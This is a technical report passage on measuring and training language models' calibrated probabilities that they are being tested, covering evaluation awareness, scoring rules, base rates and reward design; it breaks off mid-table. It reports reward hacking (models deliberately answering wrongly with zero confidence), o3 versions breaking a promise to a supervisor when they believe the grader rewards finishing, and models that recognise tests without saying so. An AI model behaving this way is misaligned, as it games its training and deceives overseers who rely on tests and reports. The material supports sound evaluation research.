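The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in 96% of cases.

This doesn't mean that the model had a credence of 0.96. A response would count as considering the possibility whether the model gave it a probability of 0.02 or 0.98. A model that began every response by noting that it was probably not being tested would have a rate of 100%.

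To judge how well the model separates tests from real use, we also need to measure the same rate in real conversations. If the model considers the possibility in 96% of those, as it does in tests, then its doing so is no evidence of a test. If it does so in 2% of them, considering the possibility is 48 times as common in tests and is strong evidence of one.

Evaluation-awareness scores from Anthropic's own tests are just as easy to misread. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states assigns the scores, which run from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires a link between the model's awareness of a test and a choice it made, so a model that was certain it was in a test but acted as it always does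 would score no more than 5. Because the score combines what the model believes with what it does about that belief, no cut-off on the scale corresponds to a credence.

Models can also mention a test far less often than they recognize one. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI's results for the older Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions, so counting mentions would have suggested that awareness was falling.

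### Good ranking without calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the reports. Suppose a collection has 100 tests and 100 real conversations, and a judge thinks 80 of the tests and 20 of the real conversations look like tests. The table compares two ways of turning these impressions into probabilities.

| Report if it looks like a test | Report if it does not | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
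| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The judge in the second row ranks the conversations as well as the one in the first, but its probabilities score worse than the 0.25 it would get by always reporting 0.5. A high AUROC shows that an evaluator with labelled examples could recover good probabilities from the model's reports, but the reported probabilities themselves may still be poor.

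Choosing questions by AUROC won't fix the probabilities either. If an evaluator adds a fifth question to which the judge always answers "test", the order of the transcripts doesn't change, but every P(eval) below 1 goes up. For example, a transcript that had zero "test" votes out of four now has one out of five.

Li and colleagues' figures suggest that P(eval) is too high, although they did not set out to measure calibration. In the experiment with six writers, P(eval) averaged about 0.5 on conversations that were all real. On a subset of the benchmarks, three newer judges averaged more than 0.83. If both averages held in a collection that was half tests and half real conversations, the overall average would be at least 0.66, whereas calibrated reports must average 0.5. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different judges and questions.

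### Correcting for the base rate

Even a model that is perfectly calibrated on a test set will usually be wrong about real traffic, because researchers fill their collections with about as many tests as real conversations. The correction follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form. (The odds of a proposition with probability q are q/(1 − q), so 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1.) For a conversation with a given text,

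odds of a test given the text = odds of a test before reading × L,

where L is how many times more common the text is among tests than among real conversations. Let b be the share of tests in the collection and b′ their share in real traffic. If L is the same in both, dividing one equation by the other removes it:

corrected odds = reported odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.9 that it is being tested, half of the conversations in the collection are tests, and one real-world conversation in 1,000 is a test. The reported odds are 9, the odds in the collection are 1, and the odds in real traffic are 1/999. The corrected odds are 9/999, a probability of 9/1,008, or about 0.9%.

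Counting conversations gives the same answer. If 1,000 of a million conversations are tests, and a kind of text appears in 45% of tests and 5% of real conversations, then it appears in 450 tests and 49,950 real conversations. The probability that a conversation with this text is a test is therefore 450/50,400, or about 0.9%. Nearly all the conversations that look like tests are real because there are so many more real ones.

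| Calibrated report when half are tests | Corrected if 1 in 10 is a test | Corrected if 1 in 100 is | Corrected if 1 in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

If one in 1,000 conversations is a test, a model should assign a 50% probability to being tested only when its evidence would justify a probability of 0.999 on the balanced collection. If it kept reporting 0.9 for the text in the example, its mean Brier penalty on those conversations would be about 0.80, compared with 0.009 for the corrected report.

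The formula works only if the report is calibrated on the collection, and P(eval) often isn't. Five votes out of five would mean infinite odds, which would stay infinite after correcting for any base rate. The evaluator can instead estimate L directly from the votes. If 60% of the tests in her collection receive all five votes, and 4% of the real conversations do, L is 15. At one test per 1,000 conversations, the corrected probability is 15/(15 + 999), or about 1.5%.

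The tests and real conversations in the collection should also resemble those in actual traffic. Li and colleagues warn that their real conversations, which come from public sources, are unlikely to match any company's traffic. A collection with unusually tidy real conversations would make L too small for the messy ones most users produce.

The base rate depends on whether the evaluator counts conversations or distinct prompts. If evaluators send each test prompt 100 times, tests make up a much larger share of conversations than of distinct prompts. As with the weighting of repeated prompts, the evaluator should state the base rate in the prompt if she wants to test how well the model uses the evidence.

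### Evidence from real traffic

The best check would compare a model's stated probabilities with the frequency of tests in a developer's own conversations, labeled using the record of who sent them. No such comparison appears to have been published, though some results come close.

In a comment on *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, a reader describes trying similar questions on prompts from Anthropic staff's use of Claude Code, a coding agent. Claude Sonnet 4 said that 94 of 100 randomly chosen prompts were real in all three of its attempts. Judging by how the other six looked, the commenter thought they might indeed have been internal tests. The rate of false alarms was far lower than in *EvalDetectBench*, but it depended on the wording. Another question from the pilot, which asked the model to help an auditor find synthetic conversations, produced many more false alarms. The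 model also gave verdicts instead of probabilities.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared tests with real traffic on a much larger scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an older model, cut them off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. The new model showed signs of detecting a test about as often in these simulations as it later did with real users, and much less often than in traditional tests.

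Every simulated conversation is a test by the definition used here, because the developer ran it to measure the model, but its text up to the reply comes from a real user. A model that can't tell simulated conversations from real ones should give both the same probability of being a test, and its AUROC between them should be about 0.5. One would expect similar detection rates in that case, but these rates don't show whether the shared probability is right. Williams and colleagues report how often the model detected a test, but not how likely it thought a test was.

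Users have asked models, in the middle of ordinary work, how likely it is that the conversation is a test. The answers they posted range from 2%, after a short exchange about storing integers efficiently, to 40–55%, after a request to compare two documents. Several were around 15%. This evidence is anecdotal, because people chose which conversations to use and which answers to post.

A proper measurement would have to deal with how rare tests are. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only about ten tests if the base rate is one in 1,000. The evaluator can instead sample 1,000 tests and 1,000 real conversations, then weight the two average penalties by their true shares:

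0.001 × (mean penalty on tests) + 0.999 × (mean penalty on real conversations).

The Brier penalty would be 0.023 for always reporting 0.15 and 0.001 for always reporting 0.001. It barely changes for smaller errors: always reporting 0.0001, which is ten times too low, raises it by less than 0.000001. The same error raises the log penalty by about 18%, from 0.0079 to 0.0093, so the log score is the better choice for a proposition this rare.

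### The question as evidence

A model that gives a 15% probability that it is being tested in an ordinary conversation may still be well calibrated. Evaluators often ask this question and users seldom do, so being asked is itself evidence of a test. The pilot paper notes this problem in its own method.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and that the question comes up in 20% of tests but only one in 10,000 real conversations. Ten million conversations then include 2,000 tests and 999 real conversations in which the question comes up. The model's credence that it is being tested should be 0.001 before the question and 2,000/2,999, or about 0.67, after it. Both credences are calibrated, but only the lower one describes the model's situation while it was doing its work. For a credence of 15% after the question to be right, the question would need to be about 176 times as likely to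 come up in a test as in a real conversation.

Asking the question can also change the correct label, because adding the evaluator's question to a copy of a real conversation makes the copy a test. She should ask only about the part of the conversation before her message, and label that part from the original record. It also helps to tell the model that she asks the question equally often after tests and real conversations, because if the model believes her, the question is no longer evidence for either answer.

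Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly to limit this problem. If the question raises the odds of a test by the same factor for every conversation, the order of the probabilities stays the same. Votes are less protected. In the example, the question multiplies the odds by 2,000, so prior credences of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 become about 0.17, 0.67 and 0.95. All three would have been votes for "real" before the question, but the last two are now votes for "test", so the judge appears to distinguish conversations that it would previously have treated alike. With a larger factor, all three would be votes for "test" and the distinction would disappear. Li and colleagues also note that the effect may be stronger for ambiguous conversations, which would change the order.

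### Ways to avoid the direct question

Three of the 20 questions in *EvalDetectBench* are indirect, meaning they leave out the word "test". One asks whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. This wording is less suggestive, but harm is a different matter from testing. A real conversation about film trivia, for example, is harmless but still labelled 0 (not a test). The search for the best questions selected the harm question for only one of six judges, while a question about whether the conversation arose naturally was useful for four. In the pilot, less leading questions were usually worse at separating tests from real use. Even asking a model to guess the user's motives can make it suspect a test.

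An evaluator can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This adds nothing to the conversation, so it does not create the suspicion she is measuring. But models may recognize a test without writing about it. Li and colleagues cite work in which models that don't reason before answering mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, and they treat such counts as a lower bound. A mention also doesn't provide a probability. A second model could estimate the probability that the reasoning implies, but the evaluator would have to check those estimates against labels, as with any other report.

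Another method is to train a classifier on the model's activations, which requires neither asking the model nor relying on what it writes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this for six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, using 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt described a real user and the other an evaluator. At the best layer, all six classifiers separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7.

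Heidari and colleagues then compared the classifier's output with what the models wrote. They gave each model 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty, and GPT-5.4 rated every response from 0 to 3 for signs that the model knew it was in a test. The rank correlation between the two measures stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and for four of the six models it was no higher than the correlation for a random direction in the activations. The correlations may be low partly because the ratings hardly varied, with at least 93.9% of each model's responses rated 0. If only 6% of responses are rated above 0, even a classifier that orders the responses perfectly has a correlation of about 0.4. Still, an evaluator can't assume that the classifier and the model's words measure the same credence.

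The activation method has its own bias, because its training prompts state who is talking, whereas the model usually has to infer it. The method also produces a position on a scale, and converting that to a probability requires labelled conversations.

Finally, instead of asking for a credence, an evaluator may be able to compare the model's behaviour in matched situations in tests and real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This measures what a developer needs to know without giving the model a question to react to. But a difference in behaviour doesn't identify its cause, because the tasks may differ in difficulty as well as in how they look to the model. To measure the credence as well, the evaluator could offer the model a bet on whether the conversation is a test. However, if the developer can pay out only during tests, the model has a reason to bet that it is being tested regardless of what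 it believes.

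## Training a model with a proper scoring rule

The methods so far score the reports of a finished model. A developer can also use the scores to train the model, making reports with low penalties more likely. This training provides an incentive to lower the penalty, which scoring alone does not.

### From a score to a change in the model

If the report is a number computed inside the model, such as its probability of answering "yes", the developer can use the penalty as a loss, which training reduces by making small changes to the model's weights. The Brier penalty (q − label)² has a slope of 2(q − label) with respect to q. In the earlier example, where 40 of 200 identical inputs are tests, a report of 0.5 has an average slope of 2(0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6. The slope is positive, so training lowers the report toward 0.2, where the average slope is zero.

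This doesn't work directly for a probability that the model writes out after reasoning, because the model picks its words at random and that step has no slope. Developers use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several responses to one prompt, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the reward is minus the Brier penalty, and four responses report 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The table shows how far each reward is above or below the average.

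| Report | In a real conversation | In a test | Average over the 200 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.225 | −0.375 | +0.105 |
| 0.2 | +0.195 | −0.205 | +0.115 |
| 0.5 | −0.015 | +0.185 | +0.025 |
| 0.8 | −0.405 | +0.395 | −0.245 |

The report of 0.2 never wins in any single context, but it has the best average.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, spoils this by dividing these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has only two responses, 0.1 and 0.2. The reward for 0.1 is 0.015 above the group's average in the 80% of contexts that are real and 0.085 below it in the rest, so the average difference is −0.005. Division turns these differences into +1 and −1, which raises the average to 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. Training then favors 0.1 over 0.2, and it would favor 0.01 over 0.1 in the same way.

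Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in experiments with a log-score reward. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed reports to the lowest available value when the true probability was below one half and to the highest when it was above. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between reports and frequencies, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments, the ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. They calculated a similar bias for a Brier reward but did not train a model with one. The problem matters for self-locating questions because identical inputs often have different labels, so a developer should leave the division out.

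### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Most research on these rewards uses factual questions, which the model answers before stating its confidence that the answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a reward called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Let z be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

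z − (q − z)².

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)], which simplifies to

p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model can't increase its reward this way.

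If the log score replaces the Brier score, a model can get more reward by deliberately answering wrongly. When its best answer has probability p of being correct, giving that answer and reporting p honestly yields an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). For p = 0.5 this is about −0.19, whereas writing nonsense and reporting a confidence of 0 yields 0. Nonsense yields the higher reward for any p below about 0.65. A larger bonus for correct answers lowers this threshold but never removes it, because for very small p the expected log penalty is always larger than the expected bonus.

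Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. The table compares RLCR with a reward for correctness alone, on HotpotQA and on six question sets not used in training.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
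|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained for correctness had a Brier score of 0.37 on HotpotQA, which is what it would get by always reporting 100% confidence and being right 63% of the time. RLCR's score was 0.21. A model that always reported its overall accuracy of 62% would score about 0.24, so most of the improvement came from learning the right general level of confidence, and a smaller part from adjusting confidence to each question's difficulty.

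The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to reason about uncertainty did. Adding that instruction to the correctness-trained model reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without it. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model often gave competing answers confidences that added up to more than 1.

### Scoring the number or the answer

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid reinforcement learning by computing the average penalty exactly. The model answers a question and then writes a confidence from 0 to 100. Just before it writes the number, the program reads the probability wᵢ that the model assigns to each possible number i. The loss is

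Σ wᵢ (z − i/100)².

The loss is the average Brier penalty the model would get if it wrote its confidence many times. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected loss is the average of (i/100 − p)², weighted by the probability the model gives each number i, plus a constant. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the i for which i/100 is closest to p.

Other methods apply the scoring rule to the probability of the answer itself. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) do this for a small model that routes legal documents. The model writes no text and gives each yes-or-no question a single probability, which is scored directly during training. They note that when labels are known, this method has the same optimum as reinforcement learning but without its random variation.

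The two approaches lead a model to write different replies. If 20% of the contexts in which the model sees a given input are tests, training on the probability of "yes" leads it to say "yes" in 20% of its replies. ConfTuner leads it to write "20" every time, so a user can learn the model's credence from a single reply.

ConfTuner lowered the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA, and its average ECE on four other question sets from 0.23 to 0.13. The ECE of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA fell less, from 0.63 to 0.42. Whole percentages are also too coarse for propositions that are rarely true. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, the closest available number is 0, so the developer would need to offer finer steps.

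### Confidence reward hacking

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to answer wrongly on purpose when the reward favours it, which they call confidence reward hacking. They trained three small models with different rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on the easy and hard parts of a modified HotpotQA, and on the easy part of DeepMath, a mathematics dataset.

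| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63% | 20% | 51% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53% | 10% | 0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Brier or log score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With only a scoring rule as the reward, the model could get a perfect score by always giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. It learned to do this, sometimes answering just "Unknown". Doubling the Brier penalty changes the expected reward for an honest report to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. This explains why the damage on HotpotQA was greatest for hard questions. But the threshold doesn't predict every result, since the same reward left accuracy on hard problems from another mathematics set, BigMath, at about 32%.

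Rewards that are safe from hacking can still produce different errors. Tan and colleagues ordered several such rewards by how heavily they penalize overstating confidence relative to understating it. Reporting the true probability is optimal under all of them, but models trained with rewards that penalize overstatement less generally ended up more overconfident. The choice among strictly proper rules therefore matters more in training than in theory, because training stops before it reaches the optimum.

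*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) extends RLCR by having the model state a confidence r that its reasoning is sound as well as a confidence q in its answer. It adds a penalty proportional to (q − r)² when the answer is correct and to r² when it is wrong. For Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics, this reduced the ECE on other subjects from 0.22 with RLCR to 0.17. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.19, and accuracy on mathematics rose from 52% to 57%.

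However, the extra penalties make the reward improper. If both have a weight of 1 and the model is free to choose r, the reward is highest at

q = p/(1 + p(1 − p)),

which is 0.4 when the true probability is 0.5. Since models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, a push towards lower reports could by itself account for some of the improvement. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE on other subjects fell from 0.20 to 0.16, while its AUROC stayed at 0.54, so the model got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

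### A reward for self-locating questions

A self-locating question such as "Is it now 2026?" needs no separate answer, so the reward can be just −(q − label)². In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, this kind of reward destroyed accuracy because the model chose the answer and so controlled the label. A model can't change what year it is, so neither this reward nor the log score gives it a reason to be wrong on purpose. The exceptions are propositions that the model can make true, such as the earlier example that its finished answer will have fewer than 500 words.

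The difficulty moves to the data. Conversations that all take place in the same year can't teach a model to tell one year from another, so the developer needs contexts with different true labels:

- for the year, stored conversations from several years, with explicit dates removed from some of them
- for tests, both evaluators' prompts and customers' conversations, labelled from the record of who sent them
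- for position, runs in which a coin toss decides which copy gets the question.

The proportions of different kinds of training conversations matter as much as their variety, because the model learns the base rate of each kind. If half of the training conversations are tests but only one conversation in 1,000 is a test once the model is in use, the developer can correct the mismatch by multiplying rewards in tests by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and those in other conversations by 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Some contexts, such as those after training ends, can never supply a reward.

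### How adding up rewards changes the credence

When the number of prompts depends on which hypothesis is true, what the model learns also depends on how the code combines the rewards. No published experiment appears to test this, so the argument below is a derivation.

In the earlier case, a developer sends a prompt once after heads and ten times after tails, and asks for the probability q that she sent it once. One toss and all its prompts make up an episode. If the model currently reports q = 0.3, the reward after heads, −(q − 1)², has a slope of 2(1 − 0.3) = 1.4, which raises the report. After tails, each of the ten rewards has a slope of −2 × 0.3 = −0.6, which lowers it.

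- If the code sums the rewards in each episode, the average slope is ½ × 1.4 − ½ × 6 = −2.3. The report falls and settles at 1/11.
- If the code averages them within each episode, the average slope is ½ × 1.4 − ½ × 0.6 = +0.4. The report rises and settles at 1/2.

Both results agree with the general formula for weighted penalties. The same model, prompts, labels and scoring rule produce opposite changes.

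When the score is averaged over a batch, the group of examples behind one update to the model, the result depends on how the batches are filled. If each batch contains a fixed number of tosses, the report settles at the expected share of the batch's prompts that follow heads. As with a single average over a log, this share falls as the number of tosses grows, from 0.5 with one toss per batch to about 0.093 with 64. A developer who changed the batch size to suit her hardware would therefore also change the credence. If she instead shuffles all the prompts together and fills each batch with a fixed number of them, every average divides by the same number, and the report settles at 1/11 for any batch size.

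Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would distort these results further. Ten of every eleven prompts follow tails, so with summed rewards the report would move towards 0 instead of stopping at 1/11.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to responses with several answers, each with its own confidence. It adds up the correctness rewards but averages the Brier penalties. The averaging doesn't bias the confidences, because the number of answers is fixed in advance, but it could if the model wrote more answers in cases where they were more often wrong.

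*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) had already proposed teaching a system a position on Sleeping Beauty by rewarding correct guesses about the coin. Rewards per experiment would encourage halfer reasoning, and rewards per waking would encourage thirder reasoning. A proper scoring rule would suit this purpose better. A system rewarded for guesses could always guess tails and do as well as possible under either scheme, because heads and tails earn the same on average when there is one reward per experiment. Under the Brier score, the best credence in heads to report is 1/2 with rewards per experiment and 1/3 with rewards per waking.

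### Whether calibration carries over

Training a model on self-locating questions takes effort, so it would help if calibration learned on factual questions transferred to questions about the model's own situation. No study appears to have tested this transfer directly.

Calibration carries over between factual subjects to some extent, as it did for RLCR and ConfTuner. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model only on mathematics and found that it became much better calibrated on obscure factual questions, although it could answer very few of them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), models trained on trivia became better at telling which school science questions they could answer.

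On topics outside its training, a model's confidence may track how strongly it favours an answer more closely than whether that answer is right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Training raised the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73. They also measured consistency, meaning how strongly a model favours one option over the others, whether or not it is correct. On arithmetic questions similar to those in training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics left out of training, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model was very confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

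Factual training could make a model more confident in the wrong year if it teaches the model to treat consistency as a sign of accuracy. A model that always gives its training cutoff year when asked the date is perfectly consistent, but it is always wrong after that year ends.

"I will answer this correctly" is a self-locating proposition, because its truth depends on which model is speaking. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) therefore comes close to this report's question. It trained models that read images to predict their own accuracy on different kinds of task, and trained the same models to predict another model's accuracy. Training on its own results taught a model how accurate it was overall. Beyond that, the model learned only what is hard for models in general, since it predicted which new kinds of task would be hard for it no better than after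 training on the other model's results.

To report 0.2 for "this is a test", a model also needs to know that 20% of conversations like this one are tests, which it can't learn from trivia questions. Training on factual questions might teach it to avoid extreme reports when it has little evidence, but the 20% figure has to come from labelled contexts or from the prompt.

### A belief or a guess at the label

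The reward depends on the recorded label, so the model's best report is its probability that the label will be 1. This equals the model's credence in the proposition only if the model expects the labels to be correct. Suppose a developer replays old conversations in training and labels them by who originally sent them. A model might be 95% sure that it is in a training run and still expect the label "test" in only 20% of such cases. It would get the highest expected reward by reporting 0.2.

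Some models learn to adjust their behavior to the grader, the program that scores their outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants. For a given version, they trained one copy on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and another on documents that reverse the two. If the copies behave differently, the version is sensitive to what it believes about the grader.

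In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the work only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader far more closely. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also more often adopted the coding style they believed the grader preferred, even when users or the leadership preferred another. The versions' preferences between parties other than the grader changed little, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents. The increase was unclear in some evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

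The experiment measured actions rather than probabilities, and the o3 run did not reward calibration, so it doesn't show that a model trained with a scoring rule reports what it expects the grader to record. It does show that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of sensitivity to the grader. Good scores wouldn't reveal it, because an honest model and one that predicts the grader's labels give the same reports whenever the labels are right.

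A developer could adapt the method to find out by training two copies of the finished model on documents that give the same frequency of tests but different rules for how the grader labels replayed conversations. If the copies report different probabilities in the same context, their reports are at least partly guesses about the label. Stating the labelling rule in the prompt would be simpler, but Højmark and colleagues avoided this because a model may recognise such a statement as a test and respond to being tested instead of to the rule.

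An easier check is to test the model on tasks that the training never scored. If it has learned to report 2/3 for 2027 but still calculates users' ages as if it were 2025, training has changed its answers about the date without changing the date it uses. This could easily happen. When van Adrichem and colleagues edited a model's weights to change its direct answer about the year, the verb tenses it used for past and future years hardly changed.

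## When scoring is selective or the report changes the facts

A strictly proper rule can reward the wrong report even when every label is correct. This happens if the evaluator scores some contexts and skips others, if the report changes the fact it is about, or if the reporter has incentives other than the score.

### Scoring only some contexts

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test. The developer has a list of her tests and scores all of them. Confirming that a conversation is real takes work, so she scores only 1% of the real conversations.

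Let p be the model's credence in "this is a test", s₁ the chance that she scores the report if it is true, and s₀ the chance if it is false. The expected Brier penalty for a report of q is

p s₁(1 − q)² + (1 − p) s₀q²,

which is lowest at

q = p s₁ / [p s₁ + (1 − p) s₀].

This is the model's credence that the conversation is a test, given that she will score it. With these numbers it is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 9.1%, although only 0.1% of conversations are tests.

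Selection does no harm if s₁ and s₀ are equal or if the chance of scoring depends only on text the model can see, because both terms then shrink by the same factor. It is therefore safe to score only conversations in English, but not to skip real conversations whose sender is hard to identify.

The developer can't detect the problem from the scored conversations alone. Out of a million conversations, she scores all 1,000 tests and 9,990 of the real ones, so a constant report of 9.1% is perfectly calibrated on the scored set and the correct report of 0.1% looks far too low. She can check calibration better by averaging the model's reports over all traffic, which doesn't require a label for each conversation. If the reports are calibrated, their average equals the share of tests, which she knows because she sent them.

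She can repair the score by dividing each penalty by the chance that she would score that context. Each scored real conversation then counts 100 times, which cancels s₀ and restores 0.1% as the best report. This works only if she knows the chances. If she weights by 100 but scores 2% of real conversations, the best report drops to 0.05%. Very small chances also make the result noisy. If she scored one real conversation in 100,000, about ten scored conversations would represent 999,000.

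Weighting the scores cannot help if the developer never scores real use. With s₀ = 0, the expected penalty is p s₁(1 − q)², which is lowest at q = 1 whatever the model's credence. This happens with "I am in training", because rewards come only during training, when the proposition is true. Training pushes the report to 1, and every logged score is perfect. The error appears only after release, when the model tells users that it is in training. The developer should leave such propositions out of the reward, because she cannot correct the reports afterwards if they are all 1.

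The chance that a report is scored can also depend on the report itself. Suppose the developer checks each conversation with probability equal to the model's report q, so that she looks mostly at those the model calls tests. The expected penalty is then q[(q − p)² + p(1 − p)], and the model can reduce it to zero by always reporting 0.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied a similar incentive in models' explanations of which factors influenced their answers. In simulations with the Brier score, when the chance of an audit depended on the report, understating the factors was the best response in 39.7% of cases. Truthful reporting was always best when that chance did not depend on the report, and was best in 98.4% of cases when every report had at least a 10% chance of an audit. Actual language models followed the same pattern if the prompt listed the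 payoff of each report. They chose the truthful report much less often when they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the audit rule.

### An oracle that is scored only when nobody reads it

Selective scoring can also be deliberate. In the AI safety literature, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Its answers may still influence the world, and if some of them are self-fulfilling, a reward for accuracy gives the oracle an incentive to choose those. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" that is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

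After the oracle answers, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from people. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. It therefore cannot increase its reward by influencing readers, and its best report is the probability of the event given that nobody reads the report.

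Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. For a company that would have made 6, the network learned to predict 6, but publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. A published prediction would have been accurate only at 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

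The design fails for a question about the oracle's own situation. If someone asks "Will a person read this answer?", every scored case has the label 0, so the best report is 0 even if people read 99% of the answers. The design fails for the proposition "I am in training" for the same reason.

Copies cause another difficulty because, after hiding one answer, the operator might ask a second oracle the same question and read that answer. The first oracle would then have to predict a world that the second had influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again, a restriction that would be hard to enforce for a language model with many copies in use. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the world model that the system uses for planning.

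### Reports that change the truth

When people read a report, it can affect the outcome it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls this performative prediction and gives the example of customers who change their finances in response to an automated credit score.

A self-locating case arises if a report about testing triggers more testing. Suppose a model reports a probability q that the next message in its conversation will be a test. A monitoring program reads the report and flags the conversation with probability q/2. Evaluators send a test next in 70% of flagged conversations and 20% of the others. The chance that the proposition is true is therefore

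f(q) = 0.2(1 − q/2) + 0.7(q/2) = 0.2 + 0.25q.

The expected Brier penalty is

f(q)(1 − q)² + [1 − f(q)]q² = 0.2 − 0.15q + 0.5q²,

which is lowest at q = 0.15. When the model reports 0.15, however, the actual chance is 0.2375. The only report that matches the chance it produces is the solution of q = 0.2 + 0.25q, which is about 0.267.

The expected penalty is 0.189 for a report of 0.15 and 0.196 for the self-consistent report. Misreporting adds (0.2375 − 0.15)², or about 0.008, to the penalty. But it also makes tests rarer and so easier to predict, which lowers the unavoidable part of the penalty, f(1 − f), by about 0.015.

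The gap grows with the report's influence. In the table, the chance is 0.2 when the report is 0 and 0.2 + b when the report is 1.

| Influence, b | Best report under the Brier score | Actual chance | Self-consistent report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
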